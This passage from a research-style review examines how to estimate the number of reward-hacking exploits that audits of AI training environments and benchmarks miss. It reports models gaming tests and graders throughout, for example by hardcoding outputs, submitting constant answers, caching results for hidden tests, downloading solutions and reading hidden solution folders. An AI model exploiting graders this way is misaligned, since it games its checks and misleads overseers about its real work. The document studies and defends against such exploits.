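The audit counts a task as hackable after one successful exploit, so it can't show whether the attacker has found every exploit. The 21 tasks in the top row of the table might each have one easy exploit that Sonnet 5.5 found three times, or several that it found once each. Repairing the known exploits would leave very different environments in the two cases.

Some tasks accept more than one wrong patch. Sonnet 4's 11 hackable tasks had 18 exploits between them. In one task from Django, a Python library for websites, the software had to return binary data correctly. One exploit returned the fixed text "memoryview" regardless of the data, and another converted the data to text and back, which fails for most binary files. A designer could count these as two routes, or as one route because both rely on the lack of a test with realistic binary data.

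That choice can determine the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good–Turing and Chao formulas to items that language models had written, such as entries in grading rubrics, and grouped them by how many words they shared. With a fine grouping, nearly every item was its own species, so the estimated chance that the next item would be new stayed near 100%. An exploit search that counts each new patch as a separate find would probably produce a similar result.

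### How the reference fix changed the count

The estimators also assume that every recorded find is real. Sonnet 4 seemed to have hacked 14 tasks until Rajan compared the passing patches with the gold patches. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the correct fix, apart from trivial differences such as "return None" instead of "return". Removing those three reduced the hack rate from 28.6% to 22.4%.

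For patches that weren't obvious copies, Rajan compared the results on 6 to 12 inputs, using scripts that another model wrote. For Sonnet 5.5, the three runs found 39 tasks with at least one passing patch, but only 35 with a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch.

False finds can distort the estimate of unseen tasks more than the count of known ones. If two of the six singletons were false, the number of known tasks would fall by 6%, from 35 to 33, while the estimate of unseen tasks would fall by more than half, from 1.5 to 0.67.

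Even the checked counts include some doubtful cases, because a patch can differ from the gold one and still be a valid fix. Rajan also reports a stricter count, which includes a patch only if it behaves differently from the gold one on an input that the fault report describes. By this count, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 12, 11 and 9 tasks in the three runs. On the newer SWE-bench Pro V2, the same kind of check confirmed exploits on 23 of 100 tasks but left it unclear whether the passing patches on another 35 were correct. The uncertainty about what counts as a find is much larger there than the 1.5 tasks that Chao's formula adds in the first audit.

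### Zero in 49 attempts

When a search has never found a particular exploit, there are no singletons or doubletons to count, but the tester can still put an upper limit on how often that searcher would find it. The 95% upper limit is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time, or (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

On KernelBench task 046, Zhong and colleagues found that none of 49 blind attempts slowed down the reference program, while attackers who could read the verifier's code slowed it down twice. The exact upper limit on the blind success rate for this exploit is 5.9%, and the rule of three gives 6.1%.

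A limit of 6% is weak, because a true rate of 1% would still give a 61% chance of seeing no success in 49 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance would be 95%. The blind search therefore doesn't show whether a few hundred more attempts would have found the exploit or whether thousands would have failed.

The limit also applies only to the searcher that made the attempts. Nothing in the 49 failures suggested that a model with the source code would succeed. Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind attacker could in principle have had the same idea, because the exploit follows from how the benchmark calculates the speed-up. Rajan's attack on 61 science tasks also found no exploits, although some of that benchmark's graders accepted deliberately corrupted answers.

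### Why training can find what testing missed

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts on an environment and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. If the environment has an exploit that works once in 100,000 attempts, the red team had a 99.7% chance of missing it. But a million training rollouts (complete attempts by the model in training) would produce ten successes on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%.

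Training runs reach this scale. *Avalon-M1* describes 200 training steps, each with a batch of 200 to 900 tasks and 16 rollouts per task, for a total of 640,000 to about 2.9 million rollouts.

However, those rollouts covered 30,509 tasks across 147 environments, so the average task received only about 20 to 95 of them. An exploit that works on only one task, once in 100,000 attempts, would probably never have appeared. The calculation with a million rollouts applies to exploits that work on many tasks, such as a weakness in KernelBench's shared verifier.

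A small success rate can also rise once training reinforces the exploit, so a limit calculated beforehand no longer applies. *SimHack* (2026) notes that a model that hardly cheats at the start may discover an exploit and rapidly amplify it. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which a chosen share of rollouts, such as half, use exploits. In its experiments, runs starting from the same model had very different onsets when the learning rate, number of rollouts or task order changed.

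A single success doesn't guarantee that an exploit takes over, though. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, the researchers calculated its exposure:

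exposure = responses per step × how often the model gives the answer × how often the judge accepts it

Exposure is the expected number of rewards that this kind of answer earns per step of 256 responses at the start of training. The untrained model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers made them more common by fine-tuning the model on small doses of them.

At least one worthless answer spread in 12 of the main training runs. The answer with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the answer that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. The answers that spread had earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. No answer with an exposure below 1.92 spread within the 300 steps.

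An exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses would have an exposure of at most 0.0026 in this setting, about 750 times too low. Ten successes in a million rollouts would also fall far short of 234. The thresholds come from one small model and very simple exploits, so they may not hold for agents that can reason about a verifier. Still, the study shows that an exploit can need many more successes after its first before it spreads.

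The worthless answers also spread only on hard problems, where the model seldom earned a reward legitimately. The training method compares each response with others to the same problem, so a lone success among failures is reinforced much more strongly. On easy problems, answers with exposures of up to 9.4 didn't spread. A test that finds no exploit spreading on easy problems may therefore be weak evidence about training on hard ones.

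### What Avalon-M1's developers fixed during training

The developers of Avalon-M1 merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments during training, despite their earlier audits. They conclude that training the model is the most thorough audit, because many kinds of flaw first appeared in its rollouts rather than in code review.

Many of the 305 fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks or grading errors that agents could not exploit. For each kind of fix, the table gives the number of environments that needed at least one, so an environment can be counted in several rows.

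| Problem | Environments |
|---|---|
| **Exploits** | |
| Feedback revealed answers or hidden test names | 60 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Agents passed off existing programs as their own work | 15 |
| Agents could recover solutions from files, version history or the network | 14 |
| The reward favoured pointless activity or passivity | 11 |
| Agents could store the answers to public test cases | 2 |
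| **Other faults** | |
| Crashes and limits ended sessions | 49 |
| The environment graded repeat submissions again | 48 |
| Tasks were impossible, or the grader was wrong | 34 |
| Agents interfered with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| An input that earned no grade ended the session | 24 |
| The environment blocked honest work or hid results | 23 |
| The grading model failed | 11 |
| Task lists were faulty | 3 |

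At least 60 environments therefore had a flaw in the first group. The paper doesn't break down the 305 fixes by group, and some environments were added after training had started, so the table doesn't measure how many flaws the first audits missed. It does show that many flaws remained after the audits before training.

Some of the exploits would have been hard to anticipate. One task asked agents to write a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. The test programs were public, so the environment also graded each compiler on altered copies with different names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs and stored each result under a code that ignored names and spacing. Its submission matched all 518 altered programs to stored results and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

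The developers found such cases by examining between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They searched for suspicious commands and for large groups of sessions with identical scores. In an environment where agents had to build a program that runs WebAssembly code, 53 of 225 sessions scored 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every test earned exactly this score, which was about 75% of the best legitimate score.

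OpenSWE is a set of coding tasks whose developers had removed the solutions from the version history. In one audit after that change, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the solutions from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses within a given testing budget. The paper is about harmful responses from language models, but the same mathematics applies to exploits.

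Take one hypothesis that an attack succeeds with probability p, and another that it succeeds half as often. If n independent attempts all fail, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by:

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 300 clean attempts and p = 1%, this factor is 0.22. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 18%. With p = 1 in 100,000, the factor is 0.9985, and the probability falls only to 49.96%. The 300 clean attempts therefore provide useful evidence about common exploits but almost none about rare ones.

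Kaur then rearranges the formula to find the lowest rate for which a given number of attempts is enough. If a tester can make 100,000 attempts and wants a clean result to halve the odds, p must be at least about 1.4 in 100,000. The exploit in the training example is just below this limit. Halving the odds for that exploit would take 138,629 attempts, and reducing them tenfold would take 460,514.

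The required number of attempts depends on which hypotheses the tester compares. It is about half as large if the alternative to p is that no exploit exists. A tester with 100,000 clean attempts would then pass Kaur's test for the example, but one with 300 would still have learned almost nothing.

A better searcher can do more than a larger number of weak attempts. In an invented example, Kaur considers a red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Simple test prompts with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much. When testing an environment, this is a reason to favour attackers who can read the verifier. But the tester has to know how often the searcher succeeds when an exploit exists, which requires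 trying it on environments with known exploits.

A confirmed exploit proves that the environment is hackable, whatever the success rate, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it isn't.

### Older limits on proving reliability

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what testers could conclude if a program ran for a long time without failing.

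They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

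If we count attempts instead of hours, 300 attempts without an exploit give even odds that the next 300 will also be clean. The probability of a million more clean attempts is 0.03%. This figure is too low for an environment that might have no exploits, because the formula assumes that a failure will happen eventually. An observer with good reasons to trust the environment, such as a verifier that agents cannot reach, could start with a more favourable belief. Littlewood and Strigini argue that most of the confidence would then come from those reasons and very little from the test.

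Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies the same arithmetic as the training example to a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Repairing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed six faults from a program. They estimated that reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23, and that the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years.

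According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 for safety-critical software highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

A training environment usually doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Developers can inspect the logs, fix the flaw and discard the affected rollouts, as long as they notice the exploit. A missed exploit is more serious if nobody is checking, or if the environment is a benchmark whose scores people have already published.

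### When an estimate is credible

An estimate of what a search has missed is credible when the same searcher makes independent attempts in an environment that doesn't change. Each of these conditions is easy to break in practice.

The probabilities in the formulas depend on who or what is searching. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how many users will meet a fault that testing missed. They insist that the sample must consist of real users' experiences, because a fuzzer's discoveries reflect how it generates inputs. For a training run, the equivalent is to sample the model that is about to be trained. Lyu and colleagues did this with 4,000 responses per set of problems, and their method correctly predicted which worthless answer would spread first in nine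 of ten further runs. But they could only make predictions about the 14 kinds of worthless answer they had listed.

Even with the right sample, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 25 observations, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

Attempts stop being independent when a searcher remembers earlier ones. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row. A hidden file contained the solution, and the models kept a memory between games. They often needed several games to discover the file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The ten games are therefore much closer to one independent attempt than to ten. Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial if the attacker uses each response to plan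 the next attack. A hundred linked attempts that all fail therefore don't justify the 3% upper limit on the success rate that a hundred independent failures would.

Finally, a repair creates a new environment. Suppose a searcher makes 100 attempts at the sorting task and replaces the interpreter every time. There are no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt finds something new is zero. If the designer then protects the interpreter, the searcher might submit zeros in all of its next 100 attempts. The estimate was reasonable for the original environment, but it doesn't apply to the repaired one. A repair can also introduce a new flaw, and Littlewood and Strigini note that testers can only rule this out by running the repaired program for a long time.

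A training run breaks all three conditions. Avalon-M1's environments changed as developers merged fixes, every training step changed the model, and the rewards from earlier rollouts influenced later ones. Counts from the whole run can show which exploits the model used, but they can't be put into Chao's formula to estimate how many remain.

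## Planted flaws as a check on the search

The estimators described so far use counts of what a search found to estimate what it missed. A more direct check is to plant flaws before the search starts and see how many it finds, because the tester knows the total number of planted flaws.

### Estimating real flaws from planted ones

The following numbers are invented. A designer plants 20 exploits in a set of environments and asks a red team to search them. The red team finds 15 of the 20, and it also finds 9 exploits that nobody planted. It has found 75% of the planted flaws. If it has also found 75% of the real ones, the total number of real flaws is:

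9 ÷ (15/20) = 12

About three real exploits therefore remain. Testers call this method error seeding. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces it to Mills, who borrowed the arithmetic from biology. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then estimate the whole population from the share of marked animals in a second catch.

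With only 20 planted flaws, luck has a large effect. A search that finds 15 of them could have a true success rate from about 51% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval). The 9 real flaws it found would then imply a total of 10 to 18 real flaws, and this range doesn't account for luck in the 9 itself.

The method also assumes that planted flaws are as easy to find as real ones. If the real flaws were only half as easy to find, the red team would have found 37.5% of them. The designer would have seen the same counts, but there would be 24 real flaws in total, with 15 left to find instead of three.

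### Are planted flaws as easy to find?

The evidence on this assumption is mostly unfavourable. Briand and colleagues cite the view of Musa, a specialist in software reliability, that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reported more encouraging results. The researchers started with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. They made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each ran on average before it failed. Both the seeded errors and the programmers' own errors ranged from easy to very hard to find.

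The paper takes this as support for the assumption that the two groups are about equally difficult, but the estimate depends on their average difficulty, which can differ even when the ranges are similar. In a few cases a seeded error corrected an existing one, so planting flaws can change the number the tester is trying to estimate.

A much larger study, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022), used over 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers on programs with injected bugs, most of them from a tool called LAVA. Three of the programs contained 204 injected bugs and at least 50 publicly reported real ones. Across all the experiments, the fuzzers found 155 of the injected bugs, or 76%, and none of the real ones. Error seeding would therefore have given an estimate of zero real bugs in these programs.

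The experimental setup explains part of this result. The fuzzers ran without AddressSanitizer, and most of the real bugs are hard to notice without it. The known bugs in one program also needed command-line options that were not switched on. The position of the bugs mattered too. LAVA inserts bugs along a path that a known input already takes, and 172 of the 204 were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In a program that identifies file types, two real bugs were detectable without AddressSanitizer, but a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that easily reached code to reach them.

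Many LAVA bugs also had the same kind of trigger, a particular four-byte value in the input. When Bundt and colleagues gave the fuzzer AFL a list of constants taken from the program, the number of injected bugs it found rose from 15 to 655, out of 861. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) had already noted that fairly simple techniques could find every bug in an older LAVA collection. A searcher can thus do well on planted flaws by learning how they were planted, which doesn't help it find other flaws.

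People had also been fuzzing some of these programs for years, so the real bugs were ones that earlier testing had missed. The flaws left in an environment after several rounds of attack and repair will likewise be ones that earlier searches missed. A designer could partly allow for this by running those searches on the planted flaws too, and using only the flaws they miss.

### Using a second search instead

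Testers don't need to plant flaws if they run two independent searches and treat the flaws found by the first as the planted ones. Briand and colleagues credit this version to Basin. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), it was first used in 1992 for inspections, where people read code or documents to look for defects.

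Suppose one search finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same:

| | Second search found it | Second search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First search found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **First search missed it** | 4 | unknown |

The second search found half of the first search's 12 flaws. If the searches are independent, it should also have found about half of all flaws, so its 10 finds imply a total of 20. The two searches found 16 different flaws, which leaves 4 for the empty cell. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, get the same number by multiplying the numbers of flaws that only one search found and dividing by the number that both found (6 × 4 ÷ 6 = 4). Chao's formula for repeated runs, described earlier, also relies on overlap but can use more than two searches.

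The estimate is too low when the same flaws are easy for both searches to find. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 10 hard ones. On average, each search finds 10 flaws, and 8.2 of these are found by both. Together they find 11.8 different flaws and miss 8.2, but the formula estimates a total of 12.2, which would mean they had missed only 0.4.

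This error is common in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the usual underestimates to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet. When Briand and colleagues tested the formulas on requirements documents with known defects, none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A rough estimate can still be useful. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations of two inspectors, the best formula led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the common practice of never doing so.

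The opposite error occurs when the searches specialise. Suppose one search can find only flaws in how a verifier reads an answer, the other can find only flaws in file permissions, and there are 10 flaws of each kind. If both searches find everything they can, there is no overlap and the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version, which El-Emam and Laitenberger prefer, adds one to each count to avoid this. It gives 11 × 11 ÷ 1 − 1 = 120 flaws, although there are only 20 and the searches have found them all.

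### Fuzzers that agree and miss most of the mutants

Mutation analysis plants flaws on a much larger scale, because a program can generate the mutants. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022), Görz, Mathis and colleagues made 141,278 mutants from seven test programs and ran four fuzzers on them. A fuzzer detected a mutant if it found an input that gave the mutant a different exit code from the original program, which usually meant a crash.

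The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached the altered code in 30.9% of the mutants and detected 8.8% of all mutants. The four fuzzers together detected 13,053 mutants, or about 9%. Their finds overlapped heavily. AFL++ alone detected 94.9% of the 13,053, and Honggfuzz, the next most useful fuzzer, added only another 3.2%.

Görz and colleagues don't apply the two-search formula themselves, but it gives an estimated total of about 12,800 flaws from their counts for AFL++ and Honggfuzz, which had already found nearly all of that number. The actual total would be over 100,000 even if a quarter of the mutants behaved exactly like the original program and so weren't flaws.

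Part of the reason is that the fuzzers also miss faults that don't cause a crash. Görz and colleagues examined 100 mutants that had survived a further 24 hours of fuzzing. Eleven behaved like the original program, five might have caused a crash, and the other 84 changed the program's behaviour in a way that was unlikely to cause one. Exploits in a verifier are usually of this last kind. Adding AddressSanitizer helped only slightly, raising AFL++'s total from 8.8% to 9.1%.

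There is some evidence that these mutants resemble real flaws. For 71 of 100 recently reported vulnerabilities, at least one of the study's mutations would have reintroduced the vulnerability after it was fixed. This supports using mutants as examples of real mistakes, but it doesn't show that mutants and real flaws are equally easy to find.

### Corrupted answers and science graders

Mutation can also test a verifier directly, by altering correct answers instead of code. Rajan, whose paper also contains the 49-task audit, did this with Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents submit results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. For 40 tasks, a script made 780 wrong versions of the reference outputs. It scaled the numbers, added noise, shuffled rows, cut off part of the data, or filled it with a constant or with NaN ("not a number"). The task's real verifier then checked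 each version.

For 35 of the tasks, the verifier accepted no clearly wrong output beyond its stated precision. Four verifiers wrongly accepted scaled or corrupted outputs. Another checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when NaN had replaced the locations of the optimum. Rajan repaired four of the five. The remaining one accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high, and someone who knows the field would have to decide how much error is reasonable.

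In the sorting task, this method would reveal that the verifier doesn't compare the output's numbers with the input's. Filling the correct output 3, 3, 7, 9 with a constant might produce 3, 3, 3, 3, and doubling it would produce 6, 6, 14, 18. The verifier would accept both. Testers would not need to think of the comparison themselves, only to know that these outputs are wrong. However, the method would not reveal the other two exploits.

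Rajan also had language models attack the same benchmark. In the one-shot attacks, a model had one attempt without seeing the tests and up to two after seeing them. These attacks succeeded on one of 67 tasks and on none of the five with loose verifiers. An agentic red team had an hour per task and was told to try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It found no exploits on the 61 tasks it finished, which included four of the five with loose verifiers.

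The attacks may have missed these flaws because the mutations started from correct answers. An agent that can't reconstruct the map gains little from a verifier that tolerates a 34% error. For the tables with NaN in them, it would still need to get the minimum values right. A loose verifier can reward wrong results, but there may be no easy way to produce such a result without doing most of the work. It can still do harm in training by giving full reward to an agent whose answer is close but wrong.

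### Little overlap doesn't prove that many flaws remain

The one-shot attacks found one flawed task, and the mutations found five others. From these counts, Chapman's formula would give a total of 2 × 6 ÷ 1 − 1 = 11 flawed tasks, with five still to be found. If the one-shot attacks were replaced by the red team, which found none, the formula would give a total of five, with none still to be found.

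Neither estimate is credible. The two methods covered different numbers of tasks and looked for different kinds of flaws. Attacks look for shortcuts that an agent could take, while mutations reveal tolerances that are too wide and parts of an answer that the verifier never reads. Their findings would overlap very little whether each method had found every flaw of its own kind or only a tenth of them.

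A tester can learn more by repeating each kind of search separately, with a second red team and a new set of corruptions. If the second red team mostly finds what the first one found, that is some evidence that few flaws of that kind are left, apart from those both teams tend to miss. Combining the two kinds of search still helps find more flaws, but it isn't a good basis for estimating how many both have missed.

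### Environments with exploits built in

Roth and colleagues plant exploits to measure how often agents use them. In their text-based games, an agent might find a bug in the game's code or a file containing the solution, and the software automatically records when the agent uses either one. The results depend strongly on which flaw is planted. Averaged over 12 models, the rate of use was 34.8% for the bugs and 12.7% for the solution files.

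In Wordle, the solution file was hidden at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many others. Agents used the file less often as it became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, used it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. A tester who used these models to check a search would have measured a detection rate of 100% at the easiest level and 0% at the rest.

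*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 tasks in which agents work at a command line. Each workspace contains an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests, and file monitors record any access to them. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model used the folder, under three of the study's five prompts.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
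|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

These rates combine an agent's ability to find an exploit with its tendency to use one. An agent that finds the folder but doesn't use it gets the same score as one that never finds it. To judge how well a model searches, a tester would have to instruct it to look for exploits, and none of these prompts included that instruction.

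The rates are also a poor guide to how often a model uses other kinds of exploit. GLM-5.2 cheated more often here than GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but less often than any of them on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. An agent that exploits an unplanned flaw without touching the folder counts as not having cheated, so the paper describes its rates as lower bounds.

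### Exploit types the searcher hasn't practised

A model trained to find exploits might do well on planted flaws only because it has seen similar ones before. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests for this with about 750 coding problems that cover 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier shows whether the submitted code works. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

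When asked to look for exploits, two of the fine-tuned models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of the exploits in the test. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. A test without the request would therefore have made Qwen look much worse at finding exploits than it was. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at finding exploits they could already find when asked, although they found a few types only after fine-tuning.

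The 35% is a better guide to how a searcher handles unfamiliar flaws than its score on types it has practised, but it may still overstate performance on flaws that nobody planned. EleutherAI put hints in the problem descriptions so that a model could in principle work out each exploit, and accidental flaws have no such hints. The test's designers also already knew about the 13 types, even though they were new to the models. Designers could reduce this problem by planting exploits that agents had found on their own in other environments, after checking that the searcher had not trained on them.
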